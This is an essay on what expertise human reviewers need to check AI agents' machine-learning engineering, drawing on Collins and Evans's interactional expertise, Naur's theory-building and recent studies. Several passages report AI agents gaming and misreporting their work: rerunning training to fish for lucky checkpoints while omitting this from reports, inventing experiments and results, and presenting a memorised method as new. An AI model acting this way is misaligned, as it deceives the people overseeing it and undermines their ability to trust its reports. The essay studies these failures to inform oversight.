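Collins and Evans tested interactional expertise with the imitation game, which they adapted from Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. A judge questions two hidden people, one who belongs to a group and one who pretends to, and tries to tell which is which.

In the best-known experiment, colour-blind people pretended to see colours normally. Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) quotes Collins's conclusion that judges could not distinguish them from people with normal colour vision. Collins attributed this to their having heard others talk about colour all their lives. According to Cardiff University, people without perfect pitch, the ability to identify a musical note by ear, failed to pass as people who had it. They had seldom met anyone with perfect pitch, so they had not learned how such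 people talk. Their failure makes the colour-blindness result more convincing, because it shows that judges can catch pretenders.

Later experiments fit the same pattern, with blind participants better at passing as sighted than sighted participants were at passing as blind. In *The Modified Imitation Game*, Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) point out that the analysis of those experiments treated the results as independent even though some participants had played more than one role, and that some judges probably asked harder questions than others. The researchers therefore gave eight blind and eight sighted people the same task, which was to describe how they would cross a street, once truthfully and once while imitating the other group. Other participants judged the descriptions one at a time. This version also produced evidence that people can pick up a group's tacit knowledge through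 immersion.

Collins took the test himself before the experiments with blind people. A gravitational-wave expert set seven questions, and Collins and a gravitational-wave physicist answered them. Nine researchers in the field read the two sets of answers and tried to identify the real physicist. *Faking it for physicists* (2006) reports that seven were unsure and the other two chose Collins.

It is impressive that none of the nine picked the right person, but the test had only one pretender and seven questions. Collins and Evans acknowledge that the organisers also banned mathematical questions, left out personal ones and edited the answers to remove differences in style. The reviewer for Physics World objected that mathematics is central to the work, and a gravitational-wave experimenter agreed. Collins has since argued that many physicists follow a paper without working through its mathematics.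 That may be true of reading, but the faulty average in gradient accumulation is a mathematical mistake, and someone could pass an imitation game among machine learning engineers under Collins's rules without being able to find it.

In the colour experiment, too, being able to discuss colours is different from being able to check them, and the judges tested only discussion. A person who cannot tell red from green can discuss traffic lights and ripe tomatoes well, but can't look at a circuit and confirm that the electrician used the red wire.

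In 2000, Collins had an argument with Barry Barish that shows what interactional expertise can do at its best. Barish directed LIGO, a project to build four-kilometre gravitational-wave detectors, and a 40-metre prototype had already achieved low noise. He said that the full-size detector would reach its target by being a hundred times longer, so no unknown source of noise could prevent this. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which increases the light in the detector. It had not, and the full-size detector would need it. Collins then asked whether the new configuration could add noise of its own. Barish agreed that it could, but regarded this as a technical nuisance rather than a fundamental obstacle.

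An engineer who plans to scale up a small training run should likewise expect to be asked whether the small run used the settings that the large one will need. Collins could ask Barish the equivalent question without being able to build a detector, although he was drawing on the arguments of Bob Spero, a dissatisfied LIGO scientist. Collins didn't think that being able to ask the question entitled him to decide, and he left the decision to the scientists because Barish would act on the answer and bear responsibility for it.

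### The experimenter's regress

Checking is harder when nobody knows what the right result is. When a second team repeats an experiment and fails to find the effect, either the effect does not exist or the team did the experiment badly. The written instructions cannot show which, because part of the skill is tacit. Judging the team's competence by whether it gets the right result is circular, because the experiment was supposed to establish what that result is. Collins calls this the experimenter's regress.

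The same can happen with a new training method. An AI agent might report that a model reasons better when trained on its texts in a new order, and a second agent might try the method and find no gain. Perhaps the method doesn't work and the first agent's gain was luck or leakage, or perhaps the second agent chose a bad learning rate, the setting that controls how far each step shifts the parameters. The first agent's supporters and the doubters will then disagree about whether the second run was competent, because the supporters will expect any competent run to show the gain.

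Software makes this easier in one respect, because an engineer can copy the code, data and random seed exactly, which nobody could do with a laser builder's skill. But an exact copy reproduces any silent fault along with the result. If the second agent rewrites the code from scratch to avoid this, any disagreement between the two results raises the original problem again.

A test with a known answer avoids the regress. Luo and colleagues could recognise impossible scores because they had flipped a known share of the test labels. Before testing a new method, a team can likewise try its training setup on an established one and see whether the expected gain appears. If it does, the setup can detect a gain of that kind, though the new method may depend on code that the established one doesn't use.

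Scientists often break the circle by judging each other. Gravitational-wave physicists considered whether an experimenter was honest, had failed before, had run a large laboratory or came from a prestigious university. Collins and colleagues call this domain-specific discrimination, and only members of the field can do it well. This kind of judgment is not much help in choosing between two AI agents. If both run on the same model, their backgrounds give the reviewer no reason to believe one over the other.

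Collins and Evans describe a similar regress about experts. People may learn who the real experts were only after a dispute is over, but they usually have to make decisions before then. For example, a laboratory has to decide whose reading of a small experiment to trust before it pays for the large one.

### Criticisms and replies

Mads Goddiksen argued in 2014 that the definitions of interactional and contributory expertise were inconsistent and needlessly vague. Collins and colleagues concede part of this. They still cannot say whether peer reviewers have only interactional expertise or are contributing to the field, but they regard such borderline cases as irritating to philosophers and harmless in practice. The ambiguity does matter for machine learning engineering, because code reviewers are a borderline case too, and people disagree about whether a reviewer must be able to do the work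 or only understand it.

Collins and Evans also reject Goddiksen's view that classroom teaching can provide interactional expertise. They say a class gives students expertise in science as teachers present it, not in research. In *Bringing tacit knowledge back to contributory and interactional expertise*, Reyes-Galindo and Duarte (2014) replied that Goddiksen had left out tacit knowledge and the socialising through which people acquire it.

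Plaisance and Kennedy (2014), in *A Pluralistic Approach to Interactional Expertise*, object that Collins and Evans had come to define interactional expertise too narrowly, as the ability to pass the imitation game. They would return to the 2002 definition, which requires only the ability to "interact interestingly" with practitioners. They think people who can do this are valuable because they bring a different perspective, which a test of how well they imitate practitioners does not measure.

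Collins and Evans reply that they never made passing the imitation game a requirement. Most of their experiments compare groups, so the results do not certify any individual. But Collins and Evans do want a minimum standard, because many people believe they understand a science when they do not. Their example is parents who became convinced that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine had caused their children's autism. These parents cared deeply and had read a lot, but they had not spent time among the researchers and could not tell which papers to disregard. Collins and Evans would ask how long a person has spent talking with specialists, which questions they would fail in an imitation game, and whether they know which publications specialists trust.

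An outsider may ask a question about AI work that every engineer has stopped asking, so a laboratory has good reason to invite such questions. But an interesting conversation about the code does not establish that it works, so it is not sufficient grounds for approving a change.

Evan Selinger and John Mix make nearly the opposite complaint to Plaisance and Kennedy's. In *On interactional expertise* (2004), they object that Collins puts activists, sociologists, critics, journalists and some science administrators on the same level, which could make the concept less valuable than a stricter one. Collins and Evans now accept that interactional expertise comes in degrees, so we can't infer much about what a particular reviewer can question just from knowing that they have it.

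A review of the book in American Scientist (2008) argues that the classification works best when one specialty is clearly relevant, whereas people in real disputes often disagree about which specialties matter. The review cites lawsuits over Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, in which American judges had to decide whether to admit evidence from epidemiology, animal experiments and structural chemistry. It also calls the word "contributory" opaque, since technicians, critics and grant reviewers all contribute to a discovery in some sense, and objects to counting ordinary abilities such as colour vision as expertise.

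The point about competing specialties applies strongly to machine learning. The Claude server bugs involved request routing, chip configuration, a compiler and numerical precision, and an expert in one of these could easily have missed a fault in another. Collins and colleagues later proposed that a mixed group of practitioners and suitably informed social scientists should decide which kinds of expertise a problem requires. Their proposal does not include a way to recognise a specialty that nobody in the group has thought of.

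### Bodies, societies and language models

The remaining dispute is whether a person can learn a field's language without taking part in its practices. As evidence that this is possible, Collins cited Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been almost totally disabled from birth but spoke fluently. The philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and Evan Selinger replied that she still had a body, with a front and a back, and that this made language possible for her. Selinger challenged Collins to show how an entity with no body could become fluent in any language. Collins and Evans have since admitted that Sacks's account is not a reliable basis for their claim, and that congenital conditions affecting early brain development may require them to modify the claim.

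Dreyfus also argued that computers could not be intelligent because they had no bodies. Collins agreed with the conclusion, but argued that the reason was that computers cannot become members of a society. In 1997 he proposed testing them by having them correct damaged text, because a good editor needs the tacit knowledge that language carries. In a 2007 paper, he distinguished tacit knowledge that depends on the limits of the human body and brain from collective tacit knowledge, which belongs to a community. He wrote that the first kind was no obstacle to automation, but that no known or foreseeable machine could acquire the second.

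Part of this argument is out of date because language models correct damaged text easily and speak fluently without a body. This answers Selinger's challenge, at least as far as performance goes. Either the editing test was too easy or a machine can absorb more of a community's knowledge from text than Collins expected. Language models also write most of the code at leading laboratories, so they contribute to the field in the plain sense of the 2002 definition, whether or not they belong to its society.

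Collective tacit knowledge may still matter for the practices of a single team. Its engineers may all know which average they intended, or that the scoring program must never be given a model's reasoning, without having written it down. A new colleague would probably learn this in meetings within a few weeks. An AI agent with access only to the code and documents would have to infer it, unless an engineer realised they needed to explain it.

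## The view that the reviewer must be able to do the work

The most demanding view is that people can verify the engineering only if they have contributory expertise, meaning they could do it competently themselves. Supporters of this view can point to the reasons behind a program, what a change leaves out, and what happens when a run fails.

### The reasons behind the code

Peter Naur made the oldest of these arguments in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). He argued that programmers mainly produce a theory in their own heads, and that code and documents are secondary. He took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A person who has a theory of an activity can do it, and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can say what each part of the code corresponds to in the real world, why it is written that way,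 and how best to change it when needs change.

Naur thought that no document could fully convey this. To change a program well, a programmer has to see that a new demand resembles something the program already handles. People recognise these similarities much as they recognise faces or tunes, without being able to state the criteria.

His main example was a compiler. A second group of programmers wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language. They had the annotated code, full documentation and the original group's advice. In several of their major proposals, they ignored facilities that the compiler already had and the documentation discussed at length, and instead suggested patches that would have destroyed its simplicity. The original group saw this instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without such advice. After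 about ten years the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

The original group was in effect reviewing code. As an argument about reviewers, Naur's case runs as follows:

1. To verify a change, a reviewer must know why the program is built as it is.
2. The code and documents do not fully convey those reasons.
3. People learn them only by building the program, or by working on it with those who did.
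4. Therefore, only someone who has worked on the program can verify a change to it.

Suppose some training code skips a few hundred batches whenever it restarts after a crash. An agent removes the skip because it looks wasteful, and every test passes. The engineer who added the skip knew that a stretch of corrupted data had caused the crashes, but never documented this. A reviewer who had only the code probably wouldn't object to the change, though one who had worked with that engineer might.

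Naur's evidence is thin, because he describes only two cases, which he had seen himself or heard about from people involved. The compiler case also doesn't quite support the view that ability is what counts. The second group was unfamiliar with this particular compiler, but they could write compilers and eventually produced the one they wanted.

Naur held that programmers who had not written the original code could still acquire its theory by working closely with people who had it, mainly by doing the work under their guidance. That is harder when an agent wrote the program, because the person who gave the instructions may never have read the code. Naur called a program dead once the team that held its theory had broken up, even if it still ran and produced useful results, and by that definition a program that no person has ever understood is dead from the start.

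### What a change leaves out

The next argument concerns faults that are not on the page:

1. Some faults are omissions, such as a missing argument, a missing test or a comparison that nobody ran.
2. To notice an omission, a reviewer must know what a competent engineer would have included.
3. People learn this by doing the work.
4. Therefore, only someone who has done the work can reliably notice omissions.

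Spinellis, in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026), adds that writing code used to be a check on the programmer's understanding, because someone who didn't understand an unfamiliar program could rarely make a non-trivial change work. A reviewer who approves an AI's change after it has passed the automatic tests faces no such check, and may wrongly believe they understand it. Spinellis supports this with psychological research in which people overestimated how well they could explain devices such as sewing machines and photocopiers. That research did not involve code reviewers, but the mistake seems at least as easy to make with code that already runs.

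Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, observed and interviewed 17 Microsoft developers and testers, whose main difficulty in reviewing code was understanding the change. They also surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and the programmers thought that finding defects took more understanding than anything else they wanted from a review. Finding defects was the leading reason for reviewing code, but only 14% of the 570 review comments that Bacchelli and Bird classified concerned defects. Most of those pointed out small logic errors, and only six raised a high-level defect.

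Of the programmers surveyed, 91% said unfamiliar files took longer to review, and 82% said reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback. They described this feedback as deeper and more likely to catch subtle defects.

These are opinions, and Bacchelli and Bird did not measure how many defects each reviewer missed. The people they studied also worked in software, so we can't tell from the study how well an outsider would have done. But if the programmers are right, familiarity with the files makes a large difference even among people who can all program. General ability would then not be enough, as it was not for the second compiler group.

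The argument about omissions is weakest in its third premise. Harry Collins, who could not have built a gravitational-wave detector, still noticed that a prototype had lacked power recycling. A checklist can also remind a reviewer to look for known omissions. The argument is much stronger for omissions that nobody has thought to list.

### Taking over when a run fails

The remaining argument is about what happens after a reviewer finds a problem:

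1. When a training run fails, or a reviewer refuses an AI's work, somebody must find the cause and repair it.
2. If only the AI can do this, the reviewer depends on the system whose work is in doubt.
3. Finding and repairing such faults is machine learning engineering.
4. Therefore, the reviewer must be able to do machine learning engineering.

Naur's other case fits this argument well. A company sold a program of about 200,000 lines that monitored industrial production. The programmers who installed it and diagnosed its faults had worked on it full time for years, since the design stage. They relied almost entirely on their own knowledge and the annotated code, and could not think of other documentation that would help. The programmers who ran particular installations had the documentation and full guidance, but regularly got stuck on problems that the first group solved easily.

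Some laboratory staff already report the dependence described in the second premise. Bodkin and colleagues quote the pseudonymous OpenAI researcher roon, who wrote that staff had no real choice but to ask a second copy of the company's Astra model to read the first copy's output. According to roon, people were still reading the code perhaps one or one and a half model generations earlier. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

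But this argument doesn't show that every reviewer must be able to do the work. A reviewer who can't repair a run can often stop it, restore an earlier copy of the model and code, and call a colleague who can make the repair. The laboratory therefore needs some people who can take over at short notice, because a stopped run can leave thousands of chips idle. Restoring an earlier copy works only if the copy was saved before the fault began. If the code has calculated the wrong average since the first day of training, the fault has affected every saved copy.

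### Cognitive debt and agentic entropy

Software researchers now call Naur's problem cognitive debt. According to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), some use the term for a decline in a person's mental engagement and skills, and others for something that happens to a team. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, uses it for a team's gradual loss of shared understanding of a system. The older term technical debt refers to shortcuts in the code that make later changes harder. According to LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, Storey says that clean, well-tested code can still carry cognitive debt if its builders can no longer explain it.

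Willison (2026) quotes Storey's account of a student team she coached. By the seventh or eighth week, the students could not make even simple changes without breaking something. They blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) defines cognitive debt as the gap between what a person or team understands and what they need to understand for their present and future work. By this definition, a team can fall into debt without forgetting anything if agents add code faster than people learn about it. Storey (2026) points out in *cognitive debt* that the loss of understanding tends not to show up as failed builds, so the team may not notice it.

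Casserini and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the 'Diff'*, use "agentic entropy" for the process in which agents make changes that are correct locally but drift away from the program's intended design. The drift leaves duplicated logic and fragile code, which make the system harder to understand, so reviewers miss more of the later drift.

In their example, a web application's rules require all database requests to pass through one dedicated layer. A user asks an agent to speed up the product catalogue by keeping recent results in memory. The agent does this, but bypasses the layer by putting a database request in another part of the program. The code passes its tests, the site gets faster, and the changed lines look harmless. A similar shortcut in an evaluation could be worse. If one module removes test questions that also appear in the training data, an agent could speed up the evaluation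 by reading the original file directly, which would put the leaked questions back in the test.

Casserini and colleagues propose writing design rules in a form that machines can check, recording the agent's reasoning and actions, and showing them to the reviewer as a graph. This would probably catch the database request, because a rule forbids it. It would help less with reasons that nobody has written down, and Naur's second group overlooked a structure even though the documentation described it. The paper does not test this proposal experimentally. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* also notes that few studies have examined gaps in people's understanding of actual software.

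These papers give good reasons to want reviewers who understand the system, but they don't require reviewers who could have built it. Casserini and colleagues ask that the reviewer be able to reconstruct the agent's main steps unaided and recognise when a step breaks the rules.

### What "able to do the work" can mean

Nobody can do every part of a frontier training run, which involves data filtering, communication between thousands of chips, numerical precision, scoring programs, statistics and much else. The same was true of large programs before AI. Storey cites case studies from 1988 in which no single developer understood a whole system. Bodkin and colleagues likewise consider it unreasonable to expect one named person to answer for every aspect of a contribution. Proponents of the strict view therefore have to specify how close the reviewer's own work must be to the work under review.

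The view could require the reviewer to be able to do the same task. This version best fits the argument about taking over, but it doesn't specify how long the reviewer may take. Claude Mythos Preview sped up a small training program far more than a skilled person can in a working day. Perhaps that person could match it in a year. If a year is too long, nobody is qualified to review the result, although anyone could time the program and run the correctness checks.

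A more workable requirement is that the reviewer practise the same specialty, so that someone who builds evaluations reviews evaluation code. They would have a good idea of what a competent colleague would include. But a change can cross specialties without anyone noticing. The specialist would also need to have worked on the program, since Naur's second group had the right specialty and still misjudged the design.

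Under the loosest version, anyone who has done similar work qualifies. That would include a manager who wrote training code in 2022 and most senior staff at the laboratories. This version is the easiest to satisfy for now, but it assumes that people keep the ability after they stop doing the work.

### Experiments on other people's code

If a program's theory is in the minds of the people who built it, other people should find the program hard to change. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment from late 2024 that seems relevant, with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. About half added a feature to a small Java web application, some with AI assistants and some without. The other 75 then each extended one of these versions, assigned at random, without AI.

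The median time was 136 minutes for code written with AI and 173 minutes for code written without it. The difference could easily be chance, since the data were compatible with the AI-assisted code taking anywhere from 90 minutes less to 38 minutes more. An automatic quality score from 1 to 10 averaged 8.49 for the finished AI-assisted versions and 8.44 for the others. The tests covered about 70% of the code in both groups.

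This result is evidence against the worry that AI-assisted code is much harder for the next person to work on, though the study was too small to rule out a moderate difference. It is much weaker evidence against Naur, because both groups extended code written by strangers. A direct test of his argument would compare strangers with people who had built the program or worked beside its builders. Some participants did extend an unfamiliar program without talking to the people who wrote it, but that program started at about 2,500 lines, a small fraction of the size of Naur's monitoring system. Two-thirds of the people assigned to extend the code never submitted a valid solution, so the results leave out anyone who gave up because the code was too hard to understand.

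Naur also expected the damage to build up over many changes that each worked, but Borg and colleagues examined only one change. One participant described how such damage begins. They had restructured part of the code to make it easier to follow but left the rest in the old style, and they expected this to cause problems for whoever came next.

The assistants in that experiment were mostly GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT, and a person directed them closely. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, studied code that agents wrote on their own. They removed the contents of certain functions from real software projects, had an agent write them again, and kept the new versions that passed the same existing tests as the human originals. An agent then worked on a further task twice, once starting from the human code and once from the agent code.

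The agents did worse on agent code in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 percentage points. Standard measures of code complexity mostly did not explain the difference. The clearest sign of trouble was that the first agent had changed how a function checked its inputs or handled errors. For example, the human version might stop with an error when a value was missing, while the agent's version carried on with a default. In training code this could produce a silent fault, because a run with a missing setting would continue with the wrong one.

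These results partly support Naur, since two versions of a program passed the same tests but differed in how well they could be extended. They also weaken his claim that nobody can recover a program's theory from its text and documents. The agents completed 39% to 75% of the further tasks, depending on the model and benchmark, when working on human code whose authors they could not consult. Naur could reply that passing tests doesn't show that a change suits the design, and he would make the same objection to the Java experiment.

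Patel and colleagues did not test people who build on agents' code, because that would have required recruiting many developers. Borg and colleagues tested people, but on code that other people had written with assistants. So neither study measured how well a human can take over a program that an agent wrote, which the argument about failed runs depends on. The answer may also vary by agent. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared five agents and found that typical changes from Claude Code had more deeply nested logic than those from the other agents, while typical changes from Codex and Devin contained no comments.

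### What the view predicts

If the strict view is right, people who stop building will lose the ability to check. Their general skill may fade, but their knowledge of a particular program can go out of date much sooner. Naur's compiler lost its structure over about ten years of human changes. Agents can make that many changes much faster, and the people responsible might not notice they had lost the theory until someone proposed a change none of them could judge.

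Comparing two groups of engineers could test the strict view against the view that understanding is enough. Suppose both groups know a program equally well at the start and continue to read, discuss and question code, but one stops writing it while the other still writes some by hand. If the strict view is right, the group that stopped should begin to miss faults that the other still catches.

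## The view that the reviewer needs to understand and question the work, not do it

A less demanding view is that reviewers need enough interactional expertise to know what to ask and to recognise a bad answer, but don't have to be able to write the code they check. A research lead who stopped programming years ago could qualify, as long as they still spend much of their time with people who build models.

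### The case for the research lead

Large scientific projects already depend on people who can understand and question work they couldn't do themselves. Crease quotes Collins as saying that no expert can have every technical skill a big collaboration needs, and adds that managers and peer reviewers must make decisions in areas they haven't trained in. A physicist who builds lasers for a gravitational-wave detector probably couldn't build its vacuum system, but has to know enough about it to plan around its limits.

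Even if each specialist checked their own part, as a defender of the strict view could propose, somebody would still have to judge whether the parts work together, and nobody can do all the jobs involved. For example, the 2026 bug that made Claude Code forgetful arose from the interaction between components that each looked fine.

Some experience also carries over from one science to another. Some directors of large physics projects, for example, never did research in the science they manage. A project manager who comes to AI from particle physics may not know what a sensible learning rate is, but will probably ask whether anyone chose the analysis after seeing the results. Distance from the work may even help, because a lead can more easily ask whether to drop a method than someone who has spent a week getting it to run, who is likely to ask how to improve it.

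### What the laboratories say people still do

Anthropic describes a similar progression in its own staff. New employees do tasks that someone else has specified, such as fixing a broken export button. With experience, they get a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and design the approach themselves. The most senior people decide which problems are worth working on. Claude can now often find its own approach to a goal, so Anthropic says the human advantage, "for now", is in choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends. One employee had written no code for about five months.

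The machine learning researcher Colin Raffel gives much the same account from outside the company. Raffel's *How LLMs could be used to make research better, rather than worse* lists writing experiment code, implementing baselines, monitoring jobs, debugging and analysing results as work a model can now do. Raffel has heard that models are worse at coming up with ideas, but suspects this may soon change.

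Agents still need steering, and OpenAI's September report found that they needed more as tasks got more complex. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, in newer figures from the company, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). A lead could use such figures to decide where to ask harder questions. But in the earlier analysis an AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, so a task with a silent fault that the classifier missed would count as a success.

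The laboratories' account only partly supports the research lead. Anthropic describes people reaching senior jobs by doing the junior ones first, so their good judgement doesn't show that someone who had never done the engineering would judge equally well.

### Questioning a claimed improvement

Suppose an agent reports that a new training method raises a small model's score on a mathematics test from 60% to 63%. A lead who writes no code can still find out a lot about this claim.

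The lead would start with the baseline, the older method that the agent used for comparison. The logs show that both methods ran for 10,000 steps, but a step took 1.0 seconds with the old method and 1.2 seconds with the new one, so the new method had 20% more computing time. After 10,000 seconds, it had completed about 8,300 steps and scored only 61%. The lead can read this score off the log, but to interpret it they need to know that training code usually lowers the learning rate towards the end of a run, which tends to raise the score. A score from partway through the run is therefore unfair to the new method. The lead should ask for a new run planned to last 10,000 seconds, which only requires changing a setting. Suppose this run scores 62%.

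Next, the lead asks how many random seeds the agent used. If it ran each method once, the new one would come out ahead half the time even if the two were equally good. If it ran each method three times, the lead can check from the six scores alone whether all three new runs beat all three old ones. With equally good methods, that would happen by chance only one time in 20, because there are 20 equally likely ways to divide six scores evenly between the two methods.

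The lead then asks for an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to see how much of the gain depends on it. Suppose the agent added a term to the loss, lengthened the warm-up (the initial period when the learning rate rises) and replaced some of the training data.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Old method | 60.0% |
| All three changes | 62.0% |
| Without the new loss term | 61.9% |
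| Without the longer warm-up | 61.8% |
| Without the new data | 60.2% |

Nearly all of the gain comes from the new data, even if the agent's report is mostly about the loss term. The lead can see this from the table, but someone has to read the code to confirm that the program left out the loss term in the third row.

After that ablation, the lead should worry most about whether the new data overlaps with the test. They can ask where the data came from and search it for distinctive phrases from the test questions. A search finds exact copies but misses questions with changed wording or numbers, so the lead should also read some of the new mathematics problems.

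Finally, the lead asks what the agent discarded. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs of an unchanged method will score about 1.5 points above the average. The lead should count the runs in the computing cluster's job records, because an agent's account of its failed attempts may be incomplete.

The lead can do all of this without writing code, but needs records that the agent can't edit and a colleague who can confirm that the program calculates the scores correctly. If the scores are calculated incorrectly, the lead could ask every one of these questions and get consistent but wrong answers.

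### What expert questioning has caught

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had experts question whole research projects done by agents. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when tables of data no longer resemble the data a model is used to. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

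The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, called its experiments "bizarre" and thought the results came from choices made after the fact. The main personality traits looked hand-picked, one measure was possibly circular, and the agent had barely justified its small training set. In a fair comparison, the agent's preferred approach was no better than the alternative. Viet Nguyen objected that the other agent had concluded that no signal from inside the model could work after trying a few that failed. Both reviewers found the writing hard to follow.

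These are faults in the choice of data, the comparisons and the reasoning, and an expert can find them without writing code. The agents did the engineering much better. They fixed their own computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to step in for only one technical problem, a bug in the software that ran the agents.

AI reviewers raised many of the same objections, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. But it listed the fatal problems among many minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. They added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have started again. Here the human experts contributed by judging which objections mattered most.

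The experiment covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues concede that they can't tell whether the AI reviewers recognised quality or just rejected everything, and for the same reason we can't tell whether the human reviewers would have recognised a good paper by an agent. More importantly for the research lead, both human reviewers had spent months doing this research themselves, so supporters of the strict view can also cite the result. To distinguish between the two views, someone would have to give the same papers to people who had only talked with such researchers.

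The research group Epoch AI found faults much like those in the worked example. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the group asked two AI models to invent a training technique as good as a recent human one they had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each AI had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training considerably. When Epoch AI compared scores at similar training times, the figure fell to 15%. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

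Both models overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by luck more likely. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). Its final report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. The reports also described elaborate mechanisms that did very little, and barely acknowledged the existing methods the models had drawn on.

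Owen and Bye say the reports weren't directly untrue, so a lead who read only the reports would have found little to object to. Epoch AI's researchers also read the transcripts of the models' work, which showed both models recognising that the reruns would inflate their scores. Knowing the literature helped too. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored highest by partly rebuilding the human method without saying so. It had probably memorised the method, and someone who had never heard of it could easily have taken the result for a discovery.

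### Fluent answers and inconsistent reviewers

Questioning works best when whoever is asked knows the answer and is willing to give it, as Barry Barish was when Collins asked about noise in the new detector. An agent may give a fluent answer that is false. Le Fil IA's *Neuf agents d'IA testés en recherche autonome sur des questions ouvertes* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article in The Decoder, reports that nine agents wrote 135 papers about open questions from US national laboratories. None of the papers met all the experts' requirements, and 114 failed an integrity check. Several agents described experiments that never took place.

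An agent that invents an experiment can also invent an ablation table, and further questions may only produce more invented detail. The lead therefore has to trace important answers back to a log or a saved output. An agent can sometimes do this checking instead. In the project by Kirgis and colleagues, subordinate agents invented or misrepresented results five times, and the agent in charge, which was told to double-check their work, caught all five.

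People who judge research by reading it are also inconsistent. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent the same papers to two separate committees. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on roughly one paper in four, and a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Many conference reviewers have little experience of the exact topic and only a few hours for each paper. A research lead is in a better position because they can ask for another run and look at the logs. Some of the disagreement is also probably about how interesting a paper is, which matters less when checking whether a result is true. Still, these figures are a reason not to rely on one person's reading.

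The lead also has to actually ask the questions. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT. On average, the scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests. They did so more often when a request required more scientific expertise, which is encouraging. They may have checked some of the other answers elsewhere, so the study doesn't show that they accepted the rest on trust.

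### Whether judgement will stay a human strength

If the lead qualifies by having good research judgement, it matters how long people will have better judgement than the AI. Anthropic compared the two using real sessions from January to March 2026, in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments at which the researcher had taken a direction that led the session astray before it got back on track. Anthropic gave various Claude models only the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. It preferred the choice of Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and that of Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time.

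This doesn't mean that the model had better judgement than the researchers in general, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher's decision had room for improvement. Suppose researchers take such a detour at one decision in ten, and the model would win only 30% of the comparisons at the other nine. It would then win about a third of all comparisons (0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 30% = 33.4%). In 36% of the selected cases, the judge did not prefer the model's suggestion, even though the researcher's choice had led them astray. The judge was also a Claude model and may have favoured suggestions that resembled its own.

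The improvement between models is more informative than any one model's score, because every model was tested on the same moments. With 129 cases, each percentage has a standard error of about four points, so a rise of 13 points is probably real. Anthropic suggests that research taste may be another ability that AI lacks for a while and then acquires.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, give people even less reason for confidence. They had agents develop training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in models, such as deception, and gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to develop methods for the same tests. The researchers' methods did worse than the agents' best ones, and the agents did no better when they started from human ideas. These problems had measurable goals, so an agent could try something,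 see the score and try again. The agents did badly on the personas question, which had no such score.

Choosing a promising next step is also a different skill from recognising a false result. The models in Epoch AI's test identified that their reruns would be misleading and carried on anyway. Better judgement would not have fixed this, so a human who reads the transcripts is still useful even if the model has better ideas. But a lead who can no longer tell good ideas from bad ones will find it harder to know which transcripts to read.

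### Fewer conversations to learn from

Some of the talk that builds interactional expertise is disappearing. Several teams at OpenAI have held office hours to help researchers with experiments that had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team has stopped holding them. Researchers also post fewer questions in one of the company's main channels for technical help, and as far as OpenAI knows, they aren't asking in another channel where people answer. OpenAI connects these changes with agents getting better at troubleshooting.

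An Anthropic employee described the same change as the end of a "gift economy" of small favours. Colleagues used to ask each other for help getting a script to run, and each favour made them a little more aware of one another's work. Asking Claude is faster and leaves nobody owing a favour, but the employee called each such request "a lost bid for human collaboration".

The loss may be smaller than it sounds. Requests for help with a script are often routine, and people could use the time they save to discuss more interesting problems. A lead can also ask an agent to explain an unfamiliar method at any hour instead of waiting for a busy colleague. But the agent's explanation may leave out things the team knows but has never written down. People also used to learn from the requests they answered, so an engineer who is no longer asked about crashed runs may not find out that runs are crashing.

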